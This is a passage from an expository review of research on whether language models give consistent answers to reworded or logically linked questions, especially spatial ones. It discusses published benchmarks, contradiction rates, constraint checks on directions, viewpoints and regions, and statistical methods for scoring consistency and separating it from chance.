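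| Model | Pairs | Model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
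| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

The high figures are convincing. GPT-4o-mini's rate barely changed when the team varied the temperature, and it was still 9.06% on a separate set of places that lay almost directly north, south, east or west of each other. Letting the model answer "N/A" lowered its rate only to 12.81%.

The figures below 1% are less certain. One member of the team checked a sample of the pairs by hand and found that about 2% were still ambiguous. That is more than the share of pairs counted against the best models, so ambiguity could account for much of their remaining inconsistency. The lowest figure, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with short reasoning, also reflects caution, since the model failed to give a clear yes or no at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With long reasoning this happened on only 6.5%, and the number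 of contradictory pairs rose from 2 to 12.

Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that a model often leans towards an answer because of the type of question and then writes reasoning to support it. In Llama 3.3 70B, they could partly predict this leaning from the model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. But a change of wording may also lead a model to recall different facts. In the typical model with enough cases to examine, only the facts changed in about half of the contradictory pairs, such as when the model gave two different release dates for the same film. Only the argument changed in 18%. The researchers acknowledge that they have not established the cause. In either case, a reader who saw just one of the two answers would have found the reasoning plausible.

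### Reversals when the facts are in the question

If a question supplies all the facts, faulty memory can't explain a model's errors. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described a line of people with sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked models whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. For the equivalent version, they reworded some of the sentences, as in "Bob is behind Amy". The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of questions for each length.

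With 4 people, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to both versions in 97.5% of cases. With 1,024, it did so in 67.3% and was right both times in only 56.8%. The task doesn't require following the whole chain, because a single sentence about the person at the end is enough to show which end that is. So the model may be failing because it can't easily find that sentence in a long text.

Shuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of the GPT models by no more than 1.4 percentage points. Rewriting all of them with "behind" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left of" and "right of" had a larger effect on GPT-4.1, lowering its accuracy on the original version from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered yes to 78% of the left-and-right questions, although the correct answer was yes for only half. The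 same change raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%, so which of these two models ranks higher depends on the pair of words used in the test.

Negation also made the answers less consistent. "Amy is in front of Bob" and "Bob is not in front of Amy" are equivalent here because no two people share a place. Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer as it originally had in 75.2% of cases when the sentences used the opposite word, but only 60.2% when they used a negation.

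Additional reasoning helped much more reliably than it did in CRTBench. GPT-5.4's two answers agreed in 79.2% of cases with no reasoning, 96.0% with low effort and 99.4% with high effort. But when the questions involved 2,048 people, even with high effort the model got only 65.0% of the equivalent questions right, compared with 94.0% of the original ones. Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they presented these questions, so the length may not be the only cause.

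### Three studies of ordinary rewording

These rewrites all follow a fixed logical pattern, but most people who reword a question just use different words. In the largest study of such rewording, Lunardi and colleagues gave 34 models six versions of each of roughly 53,000 multiple-choice questions and always took the model's most probable answer. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the question set. They gave exactly three different answers to between 1.6% and 4.8% of questions, and all four to fewer than 1%.

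Paraphrasing lowered most models' accuracy but hardly changed their ranking. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent. Lunardi and colleagues find this hard to explain, but their accuracy table suggests a reason. Six of the small models scored between 22% and 27% on every question set, and their scores were almost the same as each other's. They probably chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent. If so, the average for the other 28 models would be about 18% to 36%.

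Lunardi and colleagues told the model that paraphrased the questions to avoid negations, so their results provide little evidence about changes of logical form. They also told it to complete any sentence fragment naturally. This could change the question or give away the answer in HellaSwag, one of the question sets, where the task is to choose the best continuation of an unfinished text. The other five sets showed similar inconsistency, so this problem can't explain the overall result.

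Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on free-form answers. They turned sampling off and checked the rewording more strictly. They used factual questions from SimpleQA (1,129) and TruthfulQA (511), and mathematics questions from GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152). The verdict on each answer was correct, incorrect or, for the factual questions only, "not attempted". The table shows the share of question families with conflicting verdicts for some of the models.

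| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.7% | 21.0% | 15.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.8% | 28.3% | 16.4% | 11.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 39.8% | 30.8% | 31.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.5% | 25.8% | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.2% | 41.1% | 47.6% | 27.1% |

A model's verdicts can conflict even if it never gets the question right. Qwen3-1.7B, which is not in the table, had conflicting verdicts for 47.2% of the SimpleQA families but got only about 1% of the questions right, so it must mostly have switched between a wrong answer and no answer. Comparing verdicts also misses some inconsistency, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect. This helps explain the low SimpleQA figure for Qwen3-0.6B, which got almost every question wrong.

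Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, examined whether a change in a model's answers is a sign of error. They put a neutral sentence before each question and left the question itself unchanged. For example, before a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace, they wrote that many tourists had visited an ancient castle at the weekend. They tested 26 models, 16 of them on all six question sets, and usually collected 30 answers with the extra sentences and 30 without.

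They measured this as the probability that a correct answer scores higher for stability than a wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect indicator would give 1. On arithmetic problems, the figure was 0.917 with the neutral sentences, 0.861 with only repetition of the question and 0.841 with paraphrases of it. On questions about statistics, all three methods were close to guessing, at 0.597, 0.577 and 0.547 respectively.

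Paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain repetition on all six question sets. The team's explanation, that some paraphrases changed the meaning of the question, is plausible. But the result also suggests that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording is ordinary uncertainty, since a model that assigns almost equal probability to two answers can switch between them even when the wording stays the same.

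### Why the results differ so much

Passive rewrites changed few answers in CRTBench, whereas paraphrases produced conflicting answers to 15% to 30% of the questions in the study by Lunardi and colleagues. Part of this gap arises because CRTBench's percentages are for pairs of questions and the study's are for families of six versions, so the two are not comparable. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a mismatch in 5.7% of its passive rewrites. If it had answered five such rewrites of each question, and the mismatches had been independent, about 25% of the families would have contained at least one. The same calculation gives about 6% for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The true figures would probably be lower, because mismatches within a family are unlikely to be independent.

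The conflict rate also depends on the model and the task. On GSM8K, with the same questions and the same rewording, conflicts appeared in 47.6% of families for the smallest Qwen3 model and 16.5% for the largest. GPT-4.1's rate ranged from 7.7% on MATH-500 to 29.7% on SimpleQA. Strong models had their highest rates on obscure facts, which a model has to recall. Changing only the words does little harm when the question is short and supplies the facts, as in CRTBench. School mathematics problems also supply the facts, but GPT-4.1 had conflicts in 15.1% of those families.

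Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of their rewordings to future work, so faulty paraphrases may explain some of the rest. They can't explain all of it, because Faghih and colleagues also found frequent conflicts and report that their conclusions held under stricter checks.

Testers could use the question about the Ajay River to separate errors of recall from sensitivity to wording. They could ask it in both orders, first as it stands and then with the latitudes of both places included. If adding the latitudes removes the contradiction, the model probably had trouble recalling or using the facts. If the model still answers no in both orders, the wording or a general tendency to answer no is the more likely cause.

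## Testing whether answers about directions, viewpoints and regions fit together

The two questions about the Ajay River required opposite answers, so comparing them was enough to reveal a contradiction. Other spatial answers constrain each other less directly. For example, if two no-fly zones don't overlap, no drone can be inside both. A tester can ask a model several linked questions and check whether any possible layout would make all of its answers true.

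### Four constraints and how often guessing breaks them

A violation rate means little unless the tester knows how often random answers would conflict. The table gives an example of each kind of constraint and the violation rate expected from guessing.

| Constraint | Linked questions | Conflicting answers | Rate from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse directions | In which of eight compass directions is the drone from the tower? And the tower from the drone? | north-east, north | 87.5% |
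| Exchanged viewpoints | You stand at the tower facing the hangar. Is the drone front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right? And if you stand at the hangar facing the tower? | front-left, front-left | 62.5% |
| Regions | Is zone A entirely inside zone B? Do B and C overlap? Do A and C overlap? | yes, no, yes | 12.5% |
| Distances | How far is drone A from the tower? How far is drone B? Which is nearer? | 4 km, 6 km, B | 50% |

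For compass directions, only one of the eight options is the opposite of a given answer, so a random guess conflicts with that answer seven times out of eight. For distances, if the two estimates differ, only one of the two choices is consistent with them. For regions, the three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, and only "yes, no, yes" is impossible, because if A lies inside B and B doesn't overlap C, A can't overlap C.

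The viewpoint rate is 62.5%, because 10 of the 16 possible pairs of answers are inconsistent. Let the tower, the drone and the hangar have positions 0, *y* and *h* along a straight line. The drone is in front of someone at the tower if *y* > 0, and in front of someone at the hangar, looking the other way, if *y* < *h*. A drone between the buildings is therefore in front of both viewers, and a drone beyond either building is behind one of them. It can't be behind both, because *y* can't be both below 0 and above *h*. Left and right always swap between the two viewers. These rules allow the other 6 pairs.

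A model that gives the same answer to every question always fails the compass and viewpoint tests but always passes the region test. Some older models came close to doing this. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models that write text about images rarely changed their yes-or-no answer when "left" and "right" were swapped in the question.

Answers about a chain of places can also contradict each other. If a model puts A north-east of B, B north-east of C, and C north-east of A, its answers form a loop, and no map can satisfy all three. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) treats such answers as arrows between places and measures the smallest share that must be deleted to remove every loop. In this example, the share is one in three.

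### Rules that do not always hold

Only some spatial relations are transitive. If zone A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C. But if A touches B and B touches C, A need not touch C. *SymboUQ* (2026), a system that checks models' spatial answers against logical rules, therefore applies transitivity to "inside" and "contains" but not to "touching" or "near".

Inverse directions are only approximately opposite over long distances. If two places are 500 km apart along latitude 50° north, the shortest route from the western place starts at a bearing of about 87°, and the return route starts at about 273° instead of 267°, because the Earth is curved. With eight compass directions, each covering 45°, the difference matters only for bearings near the boundary between two directions, and a tester can avoid such cases.

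Left and right depend on viewpoint. *FoREST* (Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2025) gives the example of a cat to the right of a dog that is facing the camera. Seen from the camera, the cat is on the right if the speaker meant the camera's viewpoint and on the left if the speaker meant the dog's. Both answers count as correct. In ambiguous cases involving animals and similar objects, the answers of GPT-4o, now an old model, matched the observer's viewpoint 84.3% of the time with one prompt and 26.0% with another. Switching viewpoints like this is a contradiction only if the question states the viewpoint.

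### Linked questions about real rooms

*Seeking in Space* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tests vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In the active setting, a model starts with one photograph of a real room and moves between viewpoints for up to 40 steps. It sees the first photograph and the eight most recent ones, then answers several questions about the room. In the oracle route setting, the model receives every photograph along the shortest path that shows what it needs.

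For 17 models, the team checked 84 constraints linking two distance estimates to a comparison of the two distances, and 53 constraints linking answers given from exchanged viewpoints. The table shows how often some of these models violated the constraints.

| Model | Viewpoints, active | Viewpoints, oracle | Distances, active | Distances, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 10.3% | 13.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
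| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15.1% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.4% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23.5% | 5.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 30.6% | 18.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33.3% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36.7% | 26.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.6% | 84.9% | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 91.1% | 55.8% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The stronger models' comparisons almost never contradicted their own distance estimates, while InternVL3.5-8B did no better than chance. This is a fairly easy test, because the model gives all its answers in one reply and can work out the comparison from the estimates. The result doesn't show that the answers would agree if the tester asked each question in a new conversation.

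The constraint also misses errors that affect all distances alike, because a model that halves every distance still ranks them correctly. This matters because the typical estimate was too short for 20 of the 23 models in the full study.

Models violated viewpoint constraints much more often. The six proprietary models violated between 10% and 37% of them in the active setting, although these percentages come from few pairs. For Claude Opus, 15.1% is 8 pairs out of 53. The team counted only pairs in which the model answered both questions, which favours cautious models. GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest rate but attempted only 60.8% of the answerable questions in the active setting. Its rate rose on the oracle route, whereas the other five models' rates fell.

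Liu and colleagues put the violation rate expected from guessing at 75%, not 62.5%, because they require the two answers to be mirror images, which leaves each answer only one acceptable partner. The correct answers to the pairs they chose are mirror images, but geometry allows "front-left" to pair with either "front-right" or "back-right". Some of the violations may therefore be wrong answers that would fit together in a different room.

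### Whether inconsistency is only a symptom of error

Liu and colleagues conclude that inconsistency results from wrong answers and is not a separate kind of failure. They found no violations among constraints whose questions a model had all answered correctly. This is true by definition for viewpoints, since correct answers can't conflict. It is a small but informative finding for distances, because an estimate can be close enough to count as correct and still conflict with another answer. If the true distances are 2.0 m and 2.4 m, estimates of 2.25 m and 2.2 m are each within 15%, yet they contradict the correct answer that the first object is nearer.

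The stronger evidence is that most models' answers contradicted each other less when the models received all the photographs they needed. The overall violation rates of Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol fell below 2.5%.

A separate failure would show up as more contradictions than a model's errors can explain. Suppose a model answers each viewpoint question correctly with probability *a*, makes its errors independently and spreads them evenly over the three wrong options. Two answers are then mirror images if both are right, or if both are wrong and happen to match. The expected violation rate is

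*V* = 1 − *a*² − (1 − *a*)²/3.

With *a* = 0.25, this gives the 75% expected from guessing. Claude Opus answered 72.0% of all viewpoint questions correctly in the active setting, so its expected rate is 45.5%. Its actual rate was 15.1%, so its wrong answers fitted together far more often than independent errors would. That could happen if it misplaced an object once and then answered both questions from the same mistaken layout. For this model, the data support the symptom view. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) likewise reports that when models answer related spatial questions consistently, they tend to be correct.

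Such a comparison requires separate figures for accuracy and consistency. Radouane and colleagues' score for opposite directions, such as "east of" and "west of", doesn't separate the two because, like Gu and Chen's, it counts answers as consistent only if they are all correct.

Consistency tests would also reveal a separate failure, in which a model has the right fact but answers an equivalent question wrongly. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) found this in small vision-language models that reasoned before answering. After writing a true statement such as "F is in front of K", the models gave the wrong answer to 2.4% of questions that repeated the statement and 29.5% of questions that reversed it, such as "Is K behind F?"

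In a further test, the researchers edited the reasoning of one model, Molmo-7B-D, to state the correct relation. The model then answered 99.0% of repeated questions and 96.3% of negated ones correctly, but only 17.1% of reversed ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was systematically wrong on reversed questions rather than just unsure. Misjudging the scene can't explain these errors, because the correct relation was already in the text.

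Larger models that work with text show less sign of this problem. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) gave models a relation between *x* and *y* and asked for the relation between *y* and *x*. Of 33 model set-ups, 30 answered every compass question correctly, and 31 answered every question correctly for five relations between regions. Cohn and Blackwell suspect that opposite compass directions are common in the training data. The questions also supplied definitions and used letters instead of real places, so the results don't rule out errors in a more complicated scene.

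### Compass directions in everyday scenes

An earlier study, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2025), described such scenes in words. In one, someone walks south along the east shore of a lake, and the model must say which direction the lake is in. The answer is west, whichever way the person is walking. The test had 5,760 questions, with six grammatical subjects ("I am", "she is" and so on) and ten means of travel, from hiking to unicycling. Neither affects the correct answer, so each scene forms a question family of 60 questions.

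Of the 28 models, OpenAI's o1 did best, with 92% of answers correct, and OLMo 2 did worst, with 16%. Guessing would give 12.5%. Changing the subject or the means of travel considerably changed the accuracy of some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with walking and hiking and worst with unicycling, racing and driving, and it was less accurate for "she is" than for "he is". This study extends Cohn and Blackwell (2024), who tested eight models and found that accuracy differed little between means of travel but was highest for "you are". Both papers compare only average accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers.

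A tester can also rotate the whole scene, which changes every direction by the same angle. Like rescaling, rotation leaves the layout unchanged, but it affected accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.5% for south-east and 61.4% for north. In the 2024 test, GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the answer was west but never "west" when it was east, whereas random errors would be more evenly divided.

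The overall scores also depend heavily on one type of question. Someone walks along the south side of an east-west road, and the model has to say in which direction the road is. The intended answer is north. GPT-4.5 got all of these questions wrong and every other question right, which led Cohn and Blackwell to wonder whether it had been trained on their test. In 91% of its wrong answers, it gave the direction in which the road ran, so it may have interpreted the question that way. Cohn and Blackwell admit that the wording could be better but doubt that it fully explains the low scores.

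These road questions make up a sixth of the test, and o1 got only 55% of them right. Since it scored 92% overall, it must have got about 99% of the other questions right. For the best models, the study is therefore weaker evidence of unreliable reasoning about directions than the headline figures suggest.

All 28 models date from spring 2025 or earlier. In Cohn and Blackwell's newer test, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got all 99 compass questions right, including those that combined two directions.

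### Relations between regions

Combining relations is harder with regions, because several outcomes may be possible. If zone A lies inside zone B, and B partly overlaps C, then A may be separate from C, partly overlap it or lie inside it. A correct answer must list all three. For the five region relations in *QSTRBench*, only o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 answered every question of this type correctly. More reasoning did not always help. GPT-5.2 answered 97% of all questions about these relations correctly in all three repeats at its default setting, but 91% with high reasoning effort.

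In *Evaluating Intrinsic Geospatial Topological Reasoning in LLMs*, Xie, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on real places, using 160 questions about how US states and time zones relate to each other. There were eight possible relations. The models answered first without definitions of the relations, then with them, and finally with both definitions and instructions to reason step by step. The table shows their accuracy. Guessing would give 12.5%.

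| Model | No definitions | Definitions | Definitions and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 66.9% | 79.4% | 88.1% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 75.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.5% | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.4% | 35.0% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 27.5% | 21.9% | 25.6% |

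Xie and colleagues also found contradictions in the models' explanations. Some models correctly noted that a state's boundary touched a time zone's boundary, then described the state as "within" the zone. In the study, "within" means that the boundaries don't touch, so the right answer was "covered by". Models also applied different logic to questions about the same relation and struggled to treat two time zones as one combined area.

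Calling such a state "within" the time zone is a contradiction only if the model was given the definitions, since ordinary English allows it. The definitions did not always help, and o3-mini's accuracy on "covers" fell from 75% to 35% when it received them. The study describes the contradictions but doesn't report how often they occurred, so the accuracy figures can't show how inconsistent the models were. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

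### Larger grids are not larger distances

In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested spatial reasoning on square grids of text symbols. In one task, the model had to say which quarter of the grid contained an X. In another, it had to find the letter closest to the X and the letter farthest from it. The table compares accuracy on the five smallest and five largest grids.

| Model | Quarter, smallest | Quarter, largest | Distance, smallest | Distance, largest |
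|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 22% | 44% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 35% | 76% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 98% | 61% | 96% | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 98% | 58% | 100% | 16% |

In the quarter task, the models often misread the position of the X but then named the quarter that matched the position they had given. Their answers were wrong but consistent, except when the X was near a dividing line. In the distance task, about half of the errors were arithmetic mistakes. Removing the spaces between symbols improved accuracy in the quarter task, probably because the OpenAI models then received many dots as one token and had less to count.

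A 300 by 300 grid has 90,000 cells, while a 10 by 10 grid has 100. The larger grid gives the model more text to read, but it doesn't represent a larger area unless the question says how wide each cell is. To test the effect of scale, a tester should keep the grid the same and change only the stated cell width, from 1 m to 1 km, for example. To test the effect of problem size, the tester should add cells and make each one narrower, so that the total area stays the same. For example, a 10 by 10 grid with 1 km cells covers the same area as a 100 by 100 grid with 100 m cells. We therefore can't tell from the falling accuracy in Bai and colleagues' study whether a model would treat a 5 km zone and a 500 km zone differently.

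The models in that study are also older than current ones. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, asked models to draw a route through three grid maps with obstacles, 100 times for each map. GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of runs on the easy map and in none on the two harder ones, while GPT-5 succeeded every time on all three. This shows that GPT-5 could solve those maps reliably, but not how it would do on grids as large as those Bai and colleagues used.

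## Scoring consistency and separating it from chance

GPT-5's perfect record on the three grid maps is convincing because the team ran each map 100 times. Many consistency tests ask each question only once, so some of the disagreement they find may be variation that appears even when the same question is repeated. The amount of disagreement also depends on the scoring method.

### Scores for yes-or-no answers

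The tester first puts all the answers in a family into a common form, so that "no" to "Is the drone outside the zone?" counts as "inside". Testers commonly use three scores for a family with *n* answers:

- All-answers-agree is 1 if all *n* answers are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- All-answers-correct is 1 if all *n* answers match the answer key, and 0 otherwise.
- Mean pairwise agreement is *a* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2), where *a* is the number of pairs of answers that agree and the denominator is the number of pairs in total.

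A model's overall score is the average over all families. The table compares the scores for five answers when the correct answer is yes.

| Answers | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement | All agree | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five yes | 100% | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four yes, one no | 80% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Three yes, two no | 60% | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Five no | 0% | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random guesses, on average | 50% | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

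If a model answers yes to four of five equivalent questions and no to the fifth, the four yes answers form six agreeing pairs. There are 10 pairs in total, so the pairwise agreement is 0.6. The lowest possible score for five yes-or-no answers is 0.4, which comes from a three-to-two split, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Adding a variant to a family can lower its all-answers-agree score but never raise it. A model that guesses gives matching answers to half of question pairs, but to only 6% of families of five. All-answers-agree scores are therefore comparable only between families of the same size. Pairwise agreement does not have this problem, but it can make a model look dependable even when many families contain an answer that differs from the rest. All-answers-correct is the most relevant of the three scores if someone will act on the answers.

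### Scores for probabilities and ordered answers

When a model gives probabilities, the simplest score is the largest probability minus the smallest. If three wordings produce probabilities of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90 that a drone is inside the zone, the score is 0.20. This score tends to rise as the tester adds wordings, because each new answer can widen the range but never narrow it.

For monotonicity, Fluri and colleagues used the score (1 − ρ)/2. Here ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the answers with the order they should have. If no two answers are equal,

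ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the number of places by which an answer is out of position. Suppose a drone flies outwards and the model puts the probability that it is inside at 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.10. The third and fourth answers are each one place out of position, so Σ*d*² = 2, ρ = 0.9 and the score is 0.05. A fully reversed order scores 1, and random orders average 0.5.

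The score doesn't reflect how far the answers move. If the third probability were 0.20 instead of 0.60, the violation would be much more serious, but the score would still be 0.05.

Equal answers are also a problem for ρ, which reaches 1 only if the answers have the same ties as the distances. Four yes answers followed by four no answers therefore score about 0.06 instead of 0, even though they are perfectly monotonic. If all the answers are the same, ρ is undefined. For yes-or-no answers, it is better to count the pairs where the answer is no at the shorter distance and yes at the longer one.

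### How much disagreement chance produces

Suppose a model answers yes 80% of the time to each of two wordings of a question, so the wording has no effect. If the tester collects one answer to each wording, the probability that the first is yes and the second is no is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reverse is equally likely, so the answers differ 32% of the time.

To find the effect of wording, the tester has to compare disagreement between wordings with disagreement within them. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities of yes for the two wordings. Two answers to different wordings differ with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves

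(*p* − *q*)²,

which is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference. In the table, the last column assumes that temperature zero always produces the more probable answer.

| Yes to wording 1 | Yes to wording 2 | Differ between wordings | Differ within a wording | Excess | At temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 32% | 32% | 0 points | Always agree |
| 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% | 4 points | Always differ |
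| 95% | 55% | 45.5% | 29.5% | 16 points | Always agree |

The tester might ask each wording 20 times, which gives 190 pairs of answers within each wording and 400 pairs between any two wordings. The tester calculates the excess for each family and averages it over all families. To see whether chance could explain the result, the tester shuffles the wording labels within each family many times and recalculates the excess each time. If only 1% of the shuffles produce an excess as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

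The tester should also report the average of *p* − *q*, which shows whether one wording produces more yes answers overall. That average can be zero even if wording matters a lot, because positive and negative differences cancel, whereas their squares do not.

The order in which the tester collects the answers also matters, because companies update their models. *Jagged competencies* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral on the same prompts over fifteen weeks. In a test that long, a tester who used one wording in the first week and the other in the last could mistake a model update for an effect of wording. Alternating the wordings throughout the test avoids this.

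### Repeat variation in published tests

Fluri and colleagues ran a control of this kind on GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023. They asked for the probability of a future event in four wordings, and the largest and smallest probabilities differed by more than 0.2 in about 30% of cases. When they asked the same wording four times, the difference was that large in only 6% of cases. Each probability was the median of several answers, so single answers would probably have varied more.

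In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked GPT-OSS-120B for each probability five times, and all five answers were the same in 95% of cases. Averaging the answers therefore did little to reduce the contradictions between related questions.

Averaging helped more in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), where Yuan, Alur and colleagues tested a forecasting system that combines GPT-5.1 with web search. They checked whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that covered every possibility added up to 1. Averaging ten runs reduced the error in these sums by 42%. If the runs were independent, averaging ten would remove 90% of the squared error due to variation between runs, so that variation made up about 46% of the original error. Averaging more runs would not remove the rest.

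### Why temperature zero does not settle it

Setting the temperature to zero often does not stop a model's answers from varying, even though the system should then always pick the most probable token. Fluri and colleagues found that OpenAI's models still gave varying answers at temperature zero, so they asked each question three times and took the median. Some services no longer offer the setting. Andrews and Sarkar could not set a temperature for the GPT-5.6 and Claude models they tested.

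Answers at temperature zero can mislead even if they are perfectly repeatable, because they show whether the most probable answer changed but not how much the probabilities moved. In the second row of the table above, a modest shift from 60% to 40% completely reverses the answer at temperature zero. In the third row, a shift twice as large leaves the answer unchanged. A test at temperature zero also doesn't show what people would experience in a product that uses sampling.

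### What the 73% in the Washington State University study means

The most widely reported study of repeat variation is *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025), from a team led by Mesut Cicek at Washington State University. The team asked ChatGPT whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 business research articles was true or false. They gave the free version the same prompt ten times, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, and counted the article's finding as the correct answer.

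| Answers to a hypothesis | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten correct | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| All ten wrong | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Mixed | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The 72.9% is the share of hypotheses that the model got right all ten times. It gave ten matching answers for 86.8% of hypotheses, which includes those it got wrong every time. Cicek and colleagues also report this second figure, as "prompt-level" consistency, but in their abstract they call consistency poor because more than a quarter of the cases had at least one wrong answer. In more than half of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer all ten times.

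SciTechDaily added to the confusion by reporting that ChatGPT "produced consistent results for only about 73% of the cases". ChatGPT was consistent in about 87% of cases, and 73% is the share of its answers that were accurate, as Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports.

A tendency to answer "true" explains some of the consistency. In 2025, the model correctly judged 80% of all hypotheses but only 16.4% of those the research had not supported. Both figures can be right only if the research supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "true" would have been at least 76% accurate and 100% consistent.

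This also undermines the team's claim that accuracy was 60% after correcting for chance. That calculation assumes that a guess is right half the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure the team names, accounts for how often the model answers "true" and how often "true" is the correct answer according to the research. Kappa would be no higher than about 0.23.

The study used only identical prompts, so it provides no evidence about wording. It does show that errors cluster, because the model was reliably right about most hypotheses and reliably wrong about others. If it had had the same 80% chance of being right about every hypothesis, it would have got all ten answers right for only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of them.

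### What a low family score implies

If a model has a 98.9% chance of answering each of five variants of a question correctly, and its errors are independent, it will answer all five correctly with probability 0.989⁵, or 94.6%. If its errors tend to fall on variants of the same question, the probability is higher, up to 98.9%.

A much lower score means that the model is less accurate on some of the variants. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, answered 98.9% of CRTBench's base questions correctly but got all five questions right in only 60.3% of families. Of the 39.7% of families with an error, at most 1.1 points can be explained by errors on the base question. At least 38.6% of families must therefore contain an error on one or more of the four rewrites, so the model's average error rate on the rewrites was at least 9.6%, almost nine times its rate on the base questions.

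The family score doesn't show why the rewrites were harder. Asking each one several times would at least show whether the model's answers varied between attempts.

### Why the family is the unit

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, in 100 families of five. If all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be

80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 80% ± 3.5 points.

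But if the model gets every question right in 80 families and every question wrong in 20, the other four answers in a family add no information to the first. The tester has in effect 100 observations, and the interval is ± 7.8 points. In general, the variance of the estimate increases by a factor of

1 + (*n* − 1)*r*,

where *n* is the number of answers in each family and *r* is the correlation between them. With *n* = 5 and *r* = 0.5, the factor is 3 and the interval is ± 6.1 points.

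The tester can also get the interval by resampling, without estimating *r*. A computer draws 100 families at random from the original 100, allowing repeats and keeping each family's answers together, then recalculates the score. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Andrews and Sarkar resampled 20,000 times for their predictions of share prices, drawing whole dates because two shares can move together on the same day. Likewise, if a tester makes several families from one template, they should resample whole templates.

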